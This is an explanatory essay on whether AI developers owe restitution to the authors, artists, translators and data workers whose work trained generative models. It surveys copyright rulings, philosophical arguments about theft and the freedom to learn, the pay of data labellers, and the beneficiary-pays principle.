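# Do AI developers owe restitution to the people whose work made AI possible?

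## Whose work went into AI systems, and what would restitution mean?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request; chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. Developers train it on an enormous stock of existing writing, art, recordings and code instead of writing out rules for it to follow. Most of the people who made that work never agreed to this use of it, and most received nothing for it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, authors, artists, lawyers and philosophers have disputed whether AI companies owe these people anything in return.

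If anyone owes restitution, it would be a *developer*, meaning a company that trains a large AI model and profits from it or expects to. The person with the most obvious claim is a *contributor*, meaning anyone whose work went into the model. Contributors include novelists, people who grade chatbot answers for an hourly wage, and many people who don't know they contributed.

### How developers make a model

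Developers first collect *training data*, the text, images, sound and code they use to adjust a model's internal settings. *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, by the legal scholars Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, lists Wikipedia, news articles, blogs, social networks, books and academic literature as the usual sources. Programs copy most of this from the web automatically. The datasets are so large that nobody checks the items one by one. The people who compile them can seldom trace an item to its source, let alone to whoever holds the rights in it, so a developer that wanted to pay every contributor would have no list of whom to pay.

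The items also don't all count equally. Developers may leave some out and train on others several times. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company gave Times articles particular emphasis.

In the next stage, pre-training, the program takes a passage, predicts the next word and checks the prediction against the word the author actually wrote. It then adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time, and repeats the process across the whole dataset. The result is a set of numbers that capture patterns in the data, not a library of the original texts, though models do sometimes reproduce passages from them. Training is expensive. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. Any account of who owes what has to consider both the contributors' material and the developer's chips, electricity and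 engineering.

After pre-training, a model is better at continuing a text than at answering a question, so developers usually train it further on narrower data, which is called fine-tuning. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the best of several answers to the same question or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer uses these judgments to adjust the model again, for instance to make harmful answers rarer.

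Last, the developer sells the model, directly to users or as a component of other companies' software. Some developers publish the model's settings for anyone to use. One company can do all of this, but often one organisation gathers the data and another trains the model on them.

### The contributors

| Group | What they supplied | Did developers ask them? | Did anyone pay them? |
|---|---|---|---|
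| Professional creators | Books, journalism, pictures, code, translations | Rarely; some publishers have signed licences | For the original job, usually; for training, rarely |
| Unpaid volunteers | Wikipedia articles, volunteer translations | No, though many had agreed to free reuse in general | No |
| Ordinary people who post online | Comments, reviews, photographs | No, unless a website's terms of use count as asking | No |
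| Hired data workers | Ratings and corrections of models' answers | Yes, they took the job | Yes, a wage or fee |
| Scientists and public funders | Research papers, methods, public documents | No; they published for anyone to read | Scientists drew salaries and grants; funders got no fee |

The rows of the table overlap, and one translator can easily belong in three of them. In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, Yamada (2026) traces how translators' work ends up in AI systems. When a client pays for a translation, the job also produces a "translation memory", a database that pairs each original sentence with the translator's version. The contract usually gives this database to the agency or the client, and the agency may sell it or use it to build its own translation software. Developers also collect paired texts from the open web without any contract, including government documents,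 film subtitles and the work of volunteers. Finally, agencies hire translators to correct machine output, and each correction, paired with the machine's mistake, is new training data.

The case also shows that it can be unclear what counts as having paid for someone's work. The translator received a fee, and a developer that bought the database from an agency could fairly say that it had paid too. Yamada replies that freelancers have little bargaining power and routinely sign over later uses. People disagree about whether the original fee covered AI training, which neither side had in mind, and most programmers and staff journalists could raise the same question about their salaries.

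Scientists contributed both papers that AI systems are trained on and methods used to build them. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, came out of research on machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues presented it in 2017 with tests on English–German and English–French translation, building on earlier published work on how a program can learn which parts of a sentence to focus on. Scientists publish such ideas so that others will use them, so their claim to payment is weaker than a novelist's. Whether the taxpayers who funded some of the work have a claim is a separate question.

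### Three sums for one van

Suppose someone takes your van without asking, for a weekend when you were not going to use it. The taker earns £500 from removal jobs, after paying for fuel, and brings the van back undamaged. Hiring a similar van would have cost £80. What does the taker owe you?

*Compensation* is payment that makes good a victim's loss. You lost nothing, so the taker owes you £0 in compensation. (If you had missed a job of your own that weekend, the taker would owe you what the job was worth.) *Restitution* means giving back a benefit, or its value, to the person at whose expense the recipient gained it. Here the benefit was a weekend's use of the van, worth £80. *Disgorgement* means giving up the whole profit made from a wrong, in this case £500, even where it exceeds the victim's loss.

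Courts have decided cases similar to the van example. *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), filed with the US Supreme Court, describes a company in Washington state that used a stored egg-washing machine for more than three years without telling its owner. The company argued that this had left the owner no worse off, but the court ordered it to hand over the profits. In Kentucky, a man sold tickets to a cave, about a third of which lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave but still received a third of the net profits.

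The scholars wrote for *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about a stock fraud. The justices held unanimously that a fraudster may have to give up his gains even if nobody proves that investors lost money. Their opinion cites the egg washer and cave cases, and one about a Virginia coal company that ran extra trains over land it had only a limited right to cross. The landowner in that case received $500 as a fair value of the benefit, an award more like the £80 in the van example than the £500.

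Lawyers do not use "restitution" and "disgorgement" consistently. The Supreme Court treated them as two names for remedies based on the wrongdoer's gain, and Justice Thomas, concurring, quoted a lower court's remark that disgorgement has "never been a precise legal term". English lawyers distinguish more sharply between what an owner could reasonably have charged and the wrongdoer's profits. Waghorn, in *Restitution for Wrongs?*, calls the first "user damages" and thinks it fairly clear that an English court would award them on the facts of the cave case. He finds it much less clear whether the court would also order the cave's owner to hand over profits.

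The legal theorist Nicholas McBride, whose view Waghorn discusses, sees the £80 as a form of compensation rather than restitution. He holds that you did lose something when the van was taken, namely the freedom to decide who drives it, and that the £80 is the price of that freedom. If he is right, someone who thinks that only losses deserve a remedy could still accept that the £80 is owed.

However, a wrongdoer does not always have to give up everything the business earned. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld an award to playwrights whose copyrighted play MGM had plagiarised for a film. The playwrights could not have made the film themselves, and they received 20 per cent of its profits, the lower court's most generous estimate of what their material had added. Of the cases here, this one is closest to AI training because most of the value came from someone other than the claimants.

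The egg washer, the cave and the film all involve a breach of somebody's rights, but restitution can also be due without one. If a bank pays money into your account by mistake, you have done nothing wrong but must still return it. This kind of claim is called *unjust enrichment*. A court asks whether the defendant was enriched, whether the enrichment came at the claimant's expense, and whether keeping it would be unjust. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want courts to apply this test to AI training and award roughly the market value of what the creators supplied, which corresponds to the £80 in the van example.

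The three sums differ even more for AI training. Someone whose restaurant review went into a dataset has lost practically nothing. Some professionals report real losses. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' body, more than a third of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI. People whom AI had hurt may have been more likely to reply, and the harm came more from competition with the finished product than from the copying. The value of the use would be the licence fee the two sides would have agreed on. Under the profit measure, a developer that spends more than it earns has no profit to give up, even though it has used the work.

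### Two kinds of justice

*Corrective justice* is justice between particular parties, and it requires one party to put right what they did to or gained from another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, Bill steals Alice's computer. Corrective justice requires him to give it back, even if Alice is already richer than she deserves. Giving her one of Charles's computers instead would not be enough, even though Charles is richer still, because Bill committed the wrong. *Distributive justice* concerns how a whole society shares its wealth and opportunities among many claimants, according to some standard such as need, desert or equality.

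A well-paid programmer whose code helped train a model may have a corrective claim against the developer, while a farmer who has never posted anything online has none. But if AI makes a few companies immensely rich and puts many people out of work, the farmer's distributive claim to a share of the wealth is as good as the programmer's, and very likely better.

The choice between the two also affects who should pay. Under corrective justice, the developer is the obvious debtor because it chose the data and receives the revenue, though dataset compilers and translation agencies may have taken some of the work. Its shareholders didn't choose the data, but they gain when the shares rise or pay dividends. Customers who get a decent translation for almost nothing also benefit from translators' past work. Many contributors are customers themselves, so a developer can argue that it has already partly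 repaid them in kind. The state may owe something too, because it taxes the profits and may have written the law under which the developer acted. Japan's Copyright Act, for example, generally allows copying for AI training. A state can also collect from people whom contributors couldn't sue. But it paid for some of the research, so it could equally claim to be owed money.

### Who says there is a debt

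The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, asked for compensation in a 2023 open letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other AI leaders. It described books and articles as food for AI systems, "endless meals for which there has been no bill". For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers and reviewed the lawsuits that creators have brought. In most of the suits, creators complained about a lack of consent, credit and compensation. Money would address only the last of these, and the paper cites research in which creative workers gave up some payment to have their names on the work.

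Developers reply that their copying is *fair use*, the rule in US law that permits some copying of protected work without permission. American judges have so far disagreed about whether it is. President Trump took the developers' side in a speech in July 2025. According to *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, he said that nobody could expect a payment every time a machine reads something, because AI companies would need thousands of contracts and China would pull ahead. (Axios has a deal with OpenAI for the use of its content.) Cost and competition with China would be reasons not to collect a debt even if developers owed one.

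Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent of several AI leaders who say that the public should benefit later. They suggest that if AI creates trillions of dollars of wealth, governments could spread it through higher taxes on AI, or the companies could fund a guaranteed income. Otherwise, they warn, America will face a rebellion. Under these distributive proposals, a novelist whose books were used as training data would presumably get the same payment as someone who had never written anything, and neither would get anything unless AI created that wealth.

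## Was it wrong to train AI on people's work without asking?

People who demand restitution usually start by pointing to a wrong. Critics accuse AI developers of at least four, and often call all of them "theft." Some developers copied books from pirate websites. Some collected material after its owners had told them not to. Nearly all used people's work for a purpose those people could not have foreseen. And some paid very little to the workers they hired to label data and grade answers. A developer could be guilty of any one of these without the others, and each has different victims.

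### Pirated books

Shadow libraries are websites that give away books without permission. Anthropic, which makes Claude, downloaded more than seven million books from them and kept the files in a central library. Meta used shadow libraries too. In June 2025, the federal judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's training was fair use but its building of a pirate library was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025).

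This accusation is the easiest of the four to establish. Comparing a model to a student doesn't help the developer here, because a student who downloads a pirated textbook breaks the same rule, however much she learns from it.

The wrong may be smaller than it sounds, though. Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book, and an author's share of that price would have been tiny. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup held was lawful. Authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, so two novelists whose books trained the same model could both have received nothing and still be in quite different legal positions, depending on how Anthropic got each book. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, but most of what contributors object to would remain even if it had obtained every copy lawfully.

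### Ignored refusals

The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to train a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), ROSS asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then bought training memos from another company, whose staff had written them using Westlaw's summaries.

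Website owners can ask visiting programs to leave certain pages alone by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Engineers proposed this convention in 1994, and compliance is voluntary. Since October 2024 the publisher Penguin Random House has put a notice in its books forbidding their use for AI training. The notice, quoted in the blogger giovanh's *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025), cites an EU rule that lets owners exclude their work from commercial data mining. In *Don’t train your model on my novel*, researchers describe similar statements in a sizeable minority of recent novels and judge that the statements probably have no legal force.

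Developers and the people who compile datasets have often ignored such refusals. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues collect the evidence in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). One group of researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of captioned images. Others found that scrapers obeyed robots.txt less as its instructions became stricter, and that some posed as scrapers with wider permissions. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a great deal of music, but the difficulties they describe affect small creators most. An illustrator can't find every copy of a drawing online, refuse every developer separately, or take the drawing back once a developer has trained a model on it.

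Ignoring a refusal is only wrong if the person had the right to refuse. A novelist could print a notice forbidding bad reviews, and reviewers would do nothing wrong by ignoring it. So ignoring a "no AI training" notice is only wrong if authors have a right to control training, and philosophers and judges disagree about whether they do. A notice does remove one defence, which is that people who put pictures on the open web without objecting have tacitly agreed to let others use them.

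### Goetze's argument from Locke

Most contributors never refused, because they didn't know there was anything to refuse. They object that developers used their work in a way they never had in mind. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Goetze turns this complaint into an argument about property. Goetze focuses on image generators such as Midjourney, which make pictures from written descriptions, but thinks the conclusion also applies to text, sound and video.

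Goetze first discards several other meanings of "art theft". An ordinary art thief takes a painting, and no artist has lost an original to an AI company. A plagiarist takes credit for someone else's work, but image generators only occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly. They also imitate particular artists. Users of Stable Diffusion got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their requests, and the company behind it disabled this only after he objected in public. But a developer could block all such imitation and would still have trained its model on the artists' work.

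Goetze concludes that the artists' main charge is theft of labour. One digital artist compared developers to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat and then deliver it to bakers. Goetze supports the comparison with an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for all to use mixes labour with them, and so comes to own the result.
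3. Artists work on free materials such as language, stories and techniques, so they own what they make.
4. A developer that takes their work without permission is like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain. The thief has done some work too, but has no right to the cake.

There are two objections to calling AI training theft. A farmer whose grain is stolen no longer has it, whereas an artist whose picture is used for training still has the picture. And artists constantly learn from one another without asking, so if using work without permission is theft, most art is theft. Goetze answers the first objection by saying that theft is wrong because it uses what belongs to someone without their consent, whether or not they lose it. But this makes the second objection harder to answer, because human artists don't ask for consent either.

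Goetze replies that artists share their work on the understanding that other artists will study it, which they mostly welcome. They had no such understanding with companies that copy billions of pictures to build a product, so those companies needed explicit permission. Similarly, posting family news on Facebook for friends does not mean agreeing to let the company use it to target advertisements. Goetze also borrows Locke's condition that anyone taking from a common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. AI doesn't use pictures up, but it produces new ones so fast that human artists may be left with too little paid work while the gains go to companies that are already rich. Goetze thinks this injustice would persist even if developers paid royalties.

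Breaking the understanding wrongs the particular people whose work developers took. The loss of paid work doesn't wrong those people in particular, because an illustrator who has never put a picture online can lose commissions to Midjourney as easily as one whose whole portfolio was in the training data. By this point the comparison with stolen grain adds little to the argument. If I may study your picture without asking, then owning it doesn't automatically give you control over who learns from it. Goetze could say that artists do have this control and have waived it for one another, but opponents deny this.

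### Shoemaker's three complaints

In *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024), the philosopher Shoemaker, one of those opponents, imagines a digital artist called David Davidson, who lives modestly on commissions and discovers that Midjourney can produce pictures in his style within seconds. Davidson might complain about displacement, free-riding or the loss of control over his style.

The displacement complaint is that Davidson will lose his customers. Shoemaker thinks this is a real harm, but one that any worker suffers when a machine takes over their job. Power looms ruined weavers without taking anything that belonged to them, and artists don't deserve more protection than weavers just because copyright covers their work.

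The free-riding complaint is that Midjourney profits from Davidson's effort and pays nothing towards it. To prevent this, the law would have to let him control nearly every use of his pictures, much as a patent lets an inventor control an invention. But patents are hard to get, because an invention must be new, useful and not obvious. Only about 56 per cent of the US applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. Copyright is free and automatic, even for a doodle, so it forbids much less. If it were as strong as a patent, painters would need licences from everyone who had influenced them, and Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay out far more than they received.

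The complaint about style is that strangers can now make posters in Davidson's style for causes he detests. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that someone who publishes a book without permission makes its author speak against his will. Shoemaker answers that a developer publishes nothing when it trains a model, and that a picture in Davidson's style doesn't make him speak unless somebody passes it off as his.

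Shoemaker considers a law that would forbid AI training but leave human artists alone, and calls it ad hoc because its only purpose would be to shield one profession from competition, and the public would probably lose more than artists gained. Shoemaker still sides with artists on the economics, comparing AI images to an invasive plant that grows in the same soil as native plants and crowds them out. The proposed remedy is much more public funding for the arts.

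I'm not convinced that a special rule would be ad hoc, because permission often depends on scale. A landowner who lets villagers pick mushrooms in her wood has not agreed to let a food company send in lorries, and she could object to the lorries without being inconsistent. But the company would leave no mushrooms for the villagers, whereas a developer who trains a model on pictures doesn't remove them. The developer may instead exhaust the demand for new pictures, and on that point Shoemaker is right that artists are in the same position as weavers.

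### Is a machine different from a student?

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), the philosopher James McIntyre looks for a rule that would let creators refuse AI training on their work without restricting human learning. Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) summarises and criticises McIntyre's two arguments.

In the first argument, McIntyre assumes that creators have something like a patent over their work. On this argument, when a person learns from a book, the reader's freedom of thought typically outweighs the author's control. AI models have no moral status and so no freedom of thought to outweigh that control. This would answer Shoemaker's worry about human learning, but McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such sweeping rights.

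He therefore prefers an argument about control over places, which doesn't require anyone to own a style or an idea. An art gallery may forbid photography and still let visitors look for as long as they like. Likewise, the owner of a website may block programs that gather training data while admitting ordinary readers.

Bozenhard objects that the rule protects the gallery more than the artists. McIntyre answers that artists can bargain with the owners of galleries and websites. A few famous ones probably can, but the rest need the exposure too badly. Sometimes the website's owner is also the one copying the work. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse.

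Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", the responsibility that creators have for how they use other people's work. We blame plagiarists, and we praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer in *Ulysses*. We can ask a novelist to explain why she borrowed a plot. Even a reader may have to explain why he is reading a book of misogynistic jokes, but nobody would blame a model for extracting patterns from it. Bozenhard thinks creative life depends on this responsibility, because without it people would care less about originality and giving credit. AI systems can't bear this responsibility, which is a reason to restrict their training but not human learning.

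Nobody can blame the model, but people chose the training data and can give reasons for their choices. Bozenhard replies that responsibility might then be spread over too many people. That reply seems weak when a single company made the decision and collects the revenue. A photocopier can't take responsibility either, and we hold its operator responsible. Bozenhard acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out what property right would follow from the idea. The idea may justify different rules for machines, but it doesn't yet explain why a developer would owe an artist anything.

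### The freedom to learn

Defenders of AI training often reject McIntyre's assumption that the freedom that matters is the machine's. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that people do the learning, with AI as their tool, and shouldn't lose a freedom because of the tool they use. On this view, anyone with lawful access to information may read it, analyse it and build on it. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

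Perault's main precedent is the search engine. Its builders copied huge numbers of web pages without negotiating with each publisher, which would have been impossible. Both readers and publishers gained. Publishers could still keep their work offline, charge for access or post a robots.txt file, but they could not publish something openly and then dictate what readers did with it. In the early 1900s, the US Supreme Court ruled against a publisher that had printed a notice in a book forbidding its resale for under a dollar.

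Perault accepts that developers should not break through paywalls and that copyright should still stop models from reproducing protected work. He expects a market in licences for private data and for showing whole articles to users. But he opposes a general duty to get permission for training, because he thinks large companies could cope with it and start-ups could not. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) gives a similar warning from a writer with no investor's stake, who cites ROSS as a newcomer that asked for a licence and was sued.

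A writer at the copyright blog Copyhype replies that nobody asks engineers, chip makers or power companies to work for free so that start-ups can compete. This is a good answer to the argument about competition, but it doesn't address the one about freedom, because readers have never had to pay separately for what they learn from a page that anyone may open.

The comparison with search is the weaker part of Perault's case. Search engines sent readers to the pages they copied, so most site owners were glad to let them in. A chatbot often answers the question itself, and Perault notes that some publishers already say their traffic is falling. This supports Goetze's argument. If people published openly on the understanding that copying would bring them readers, then copying that keeps readers away breaks that understanding, even though machines had been copying web pages for decades.

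### What the courts have held

American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. None of these factors is directly about whether the author was morally wronged. A hostile review with long quotations may well be fair use.

In *Bartz*, Alsup held that training Claude on the authors' books was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces rival writers. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

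Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected that comparison. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. He expected this flooding of the market to often make unlicensed training unlawful. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had offered no real evidence that their own works were being harmed this way. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence before the judge. Chhabria's reasoning is close to Goetze's point about speed and scale, while Alsup's is close to Shoemaker's view.

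The first American appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a panel of three, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The memo writers had turned thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judgment, into practice questions for ROSS's program. The lower court found 2,243 of them so close to the originals that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. ROSS wanted law firms to use its product in place of Westlaw, and some did. The judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. They didn't list Thomson Reuters's refusal to grant a licence among these reasons.

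The decision doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, because ROSS's program wrote nothing itself. It only returned passages from judges' opinions, which are free for anyone to use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect a quick test of how far the reasoning extends. Not all writers welcome the decision. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, an authors' group, called it a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

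Other scholars think courts are wrong to start with fair use. The law professor Bracha argues that copying purely for training isn't infringement at all, because nobody reads the copy for what it expresses. By contrast, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, has urged the judge in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. It argues that there is now a working market for training licences, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against developers.

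The issue was still open in US courts in early November 2026, when Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines*, the legal scholar Brauneis (2024) counted about twenty lawsuits against generative AI developers since November 2022. Copyright owners filed eight more AI suits in November 2026 alone, according to Harfield (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

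Courts outside the United States disagree as well. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It found some trademark infringement, because generated pictures sometimes carried Getty's watermark, but held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its complaint about the training because it had no proof that the training took place in Britain. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, since simple requests could retrieve the lyrics. That ruling undermines Shoemaker's premise that models hold no copies, though only for works that a model can reproduce.

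In 2024, a photographer lost a case in a Hamburg court against the organisation behind LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion captioned images. The organisation had copied his photograph from an agency's website whose terms forbade automated copying, but the court held that German law lets researchers mine data even when the owner objects. Commercial developers have used the same dataset.

### The people developers did ask

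Hired data workers agreed to supply their labour, so their complaint is about the terms of that work. Goetze contrasts the artists' case with Karl Marx's account of exploitation, in which workers have nothing to sell but their labour and receive less than its full value. Data workers fit Marx's account much better than artists do.

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Some workers said the work, which included reading descriptions of child abuse, had scarred them. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to pay for premises, managers and quality checks, and that its staff could earn up to $3.74 an hour.

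The workers' pay could have been unfair even if the job left them better off. A boat owner who demands a drowning man's house in return for a rope also leaves the man better off. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 at the time, and the workers presumably preferred the job to their alternatives. But if they accepted the pay only because they had few other choices, and the companies could easily have paid more, then the companies exploited them. The workers also had to read about child abuse all day, unlike a receptionist, which strengthens the complaint. OpenAI didn't set the wages, but it chose the contractor and benefited from the low price.

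### Which contributors have a claim

Authors and publishers can base a claim on piracy if a developer took their books from a shadow library, but bloggers and forum posters can't, because anyone could already read their work for free.

Most of those with a claim based on ignored refusals are publishers, news organisations and people who run their own websites. A photographer who posts only on Instagram has usually had no effective way to refuse. Many refusals came after the work was already in a dataset. The claim is clearer in the EU, where commercial data miners must respect a properly made opt-out, than in the United States, where it is unsettled whether a notice against training has legal force.

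Far more people could complain about unforeseen use, including nearly everyone who put work online before the generative AI boom. Illustrators and novelists have the best case, because they shared or sold their work on an understanding that developers then broke. That was wrong, though "theft" exaggerates it, and anyone who thinks the freedom to learn covers machines will deny that it was wrong at all. Wikipedia's volunteers have a narrower complaint. They agreed to free reuse, even by companies, on condition that reusers give credit, and chatbots often don't. Scientists publish for reuse, so they have little to object to beyond missing citations. People who once reviewed a restaurant can fairly say that nobody asked them, but it is hard to name any expectation of theirs that mattered much.

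Hired data workers have a claim against both the contractor and the developer if their terms were unfair. A lawyer paid a lawyer's usual rate to grade legal answers has no such claim. The Kenyan workers' claim is for the pay and care they should have had, and it would be valid even if every court ruled that training on other people's work is lawful.

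## Do people who only gain from a wrong owe anything?

A developer that copies books from a pirate website is the obvious one to pay for the copying, but other people gain from it too. The developer's shareholders, including some of its staff, own part of a more valuable company. Chip makers sell it hardware, customers get cheap answers, and other developers train newer models on its model's output. Most of these people copied nothing and had no say in what the developer copied.

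Under the *beneficiary principle*, an innocent person who gains from another's wrongdoing can owe the victims something as a result. Philosophers at the University of Oslo, who ran a research project on the principle, list climate change, colonialism and unjust trade among its uses. In such cases the wrongdoers are often unable or unwilling to put things right. The principle applies only if somebody did wrong. Readers who think that ordinary AI training wrongs nobody may still want to apply it to the use of pirated books or the underpayment of data workers.

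### The island and the hedge

The political philosopher Daniel Butt is the principle's best-known defender. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), he imagines four people who each farm a quarter of a remote island. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos, while B, C and D each work just enough to harvest 200. One year D secretly diverts the underground river that waters all their land, hoping to take B's and C's share. D makes a mistake and the water goes to B, who harvests 400 kilos without knowing why. C and D get nothing. D then dies, and C will starve unless A or B gives up 200 kilos.

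Butt is answering the philosopher David Miller, who gives four reasons why it can be one person's job to help another: the person caused the trouble, is to blame for it, is best able to help, or belongs to the same community as the victim. On the island only the ability to help is left, and it points to A, who has the most food. Butt thinks this is wrong because A's surplus comes from A's own work, while B's comes from the event that ruined C. He therefore adds gaining from a wrong to Miller's list.

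Butt recognises a limit to the island case. C is starving, so somebody has to help, and the only question is who. The case doesn't show that B would owe anything if C were merely poorer than before. To argue for that, Butt borrows an example that an opponent, Robert Fullinwider, devised to refute the principle. Butt's *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014) gives this version.

Your neighbour hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, and leaves a note and £1,000. An enemy of hers swaps the note for one that sends the topiarist to your hedge instead. You are on holiday. Before leaving, you wrote to the same topiarist to order the same peacock for the same price, but you forgot to post the letter. You come home and are delighted with the hedge. When someone knocks, you take £1,000 to the door, expecting the topiarist, but find your neighbour, who explains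 what happened and asks for the money.

Butt thinks you should give it to her. He reports that audiences split sharply, with some people finding this obvious and others denying it. Butt replaced the paved driveway in Fullinwider's original example with a hedge so that nobody could say the neighbour still owned the paving stones.

Butt argues mainly from consistency. If you condemn what the enemy did, you think it should not have happened. You can bring things closer to how they would have been without ending up worse off than if the enemy had left the note alone, so refusing undermines your condemnation. Butt compares the refusal to telling a child that you are sorry a bully threw her ball over your fence and that it is wrong that she doesn't have it, but that she can't have it back.

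The ball example makes Butt's case look stronger than it is, because the ball still belongs to the child, while nothing in your garden belongs to the neighbour. Someone could sincerely wish the enemy had behaved better and still think that the enemy, not you, should make up the £1,000. Butt's appeal to consistency shows that keeping the money is hard to reconcile with being sorry, but it is less clear that it proves you owe the money.

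Butt partly answers this doubt with a weaker version of the principle. He quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy's example of a man beside a swimming pool who lets a child drown when he could lift her out with one hand. Murphy thinks the man violates no right of the child's, but calls him "moral slime". Likewise, people who are reluctant to say you have an obligation to the neighbour may still agree that you would deserve blame for keeping the money. The weaker version holds that people can deserve blame for keeping gains from a wrong that harmed somebody else, but leaves open whether a court should make them pay. Butt has a practical reason for caution about courts, since no outsider can tell how much you enjoy a peacock. He thinks this is less of a problem when a large group has gained something measurable. It would be smaller still for an investor whose shares have a market price.

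### How much the beneficiary pays

The wrongdoer should normally pay first. If the wrongdoer can't or won't, the beneficiary owes at most the part of the victim's loss that others haven't already covered, and never so much that the beneficiary ends up worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

In the driveway example, the neighbour spent £500 on paving that ended up outside your house. You like it, but would have paid no more than £200 for it. *G* is £200 and *L* is £500, so you owe £200, which leaves the neighbour £300 short. Fullinwider's example seems to refute the principle because readers imagine a bill for the whole £500, which would make you a victim too. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, Goodin and Barry (2014) consider using public money to cover shortfalls like the £300.

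### Which gains count

Almost everyone has gained from some past wrong, if only because history would have gone differently without it. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens imagine two strangers who run into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb, meet there, and later make a fortune together. Without the bomb they would never have met, yet it seems far-fetched to say that they owe the injured a share.

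Barry and Wiens contrast the business partners with Susan, who receives a car as a present from Bill without knowing that he stole it from John. Bill has since vanished. Susan must give the car back, because John's claim remains unmet as long as she keeps it. Barry and Wiens call this "sustaining wrongful harm", and they think an innocent beneficiary owes a victim something only if keeping the gain has this effect. The partners' gain does not, because giving it all away would not restore anything the bomber took.

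The test covers more than stolen objects. Suppose Bill has £5,000, steals John's car, worth £8,000, and then gives Susan £3,000. Her gift comes from wealth that the theft increased, so if John can't recover from Bill, he can ask her for the £3,000. If Bill had instead been repaying a £3,000 debt to her, she could keep it.

Someone who benefits from a wrong can owe the victim something even if the victim has no claim to anything the beneficiary holds. Barry and Wiens describe a law firm that makes it harder for women to win promotion. No particular woman has a claim to a particular man's job, but the men won promotion through a process that wronged the women. They owe the women something, perhaps a new contest for the jobs. If a court orders the firm to reform and to compensate the women fully, the men owe nothing more.

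Other philosophers object to the gain itself, whether or not the victim still needs paying. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, calls this the beneficiary-centred version of the principle. On the more common victim-centred version, the duty lapses if somebody has already compensated the victim, or if the victim is dead or impossible to identify. Robert Goodin argues that the beneficiary should give up the gain even then. According to *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, he would have it go into society's general pool. AI developers could never trace most contributors, so a shareholder might owe nothing on the victim-centred version but still have to give up the money on Goodin's.

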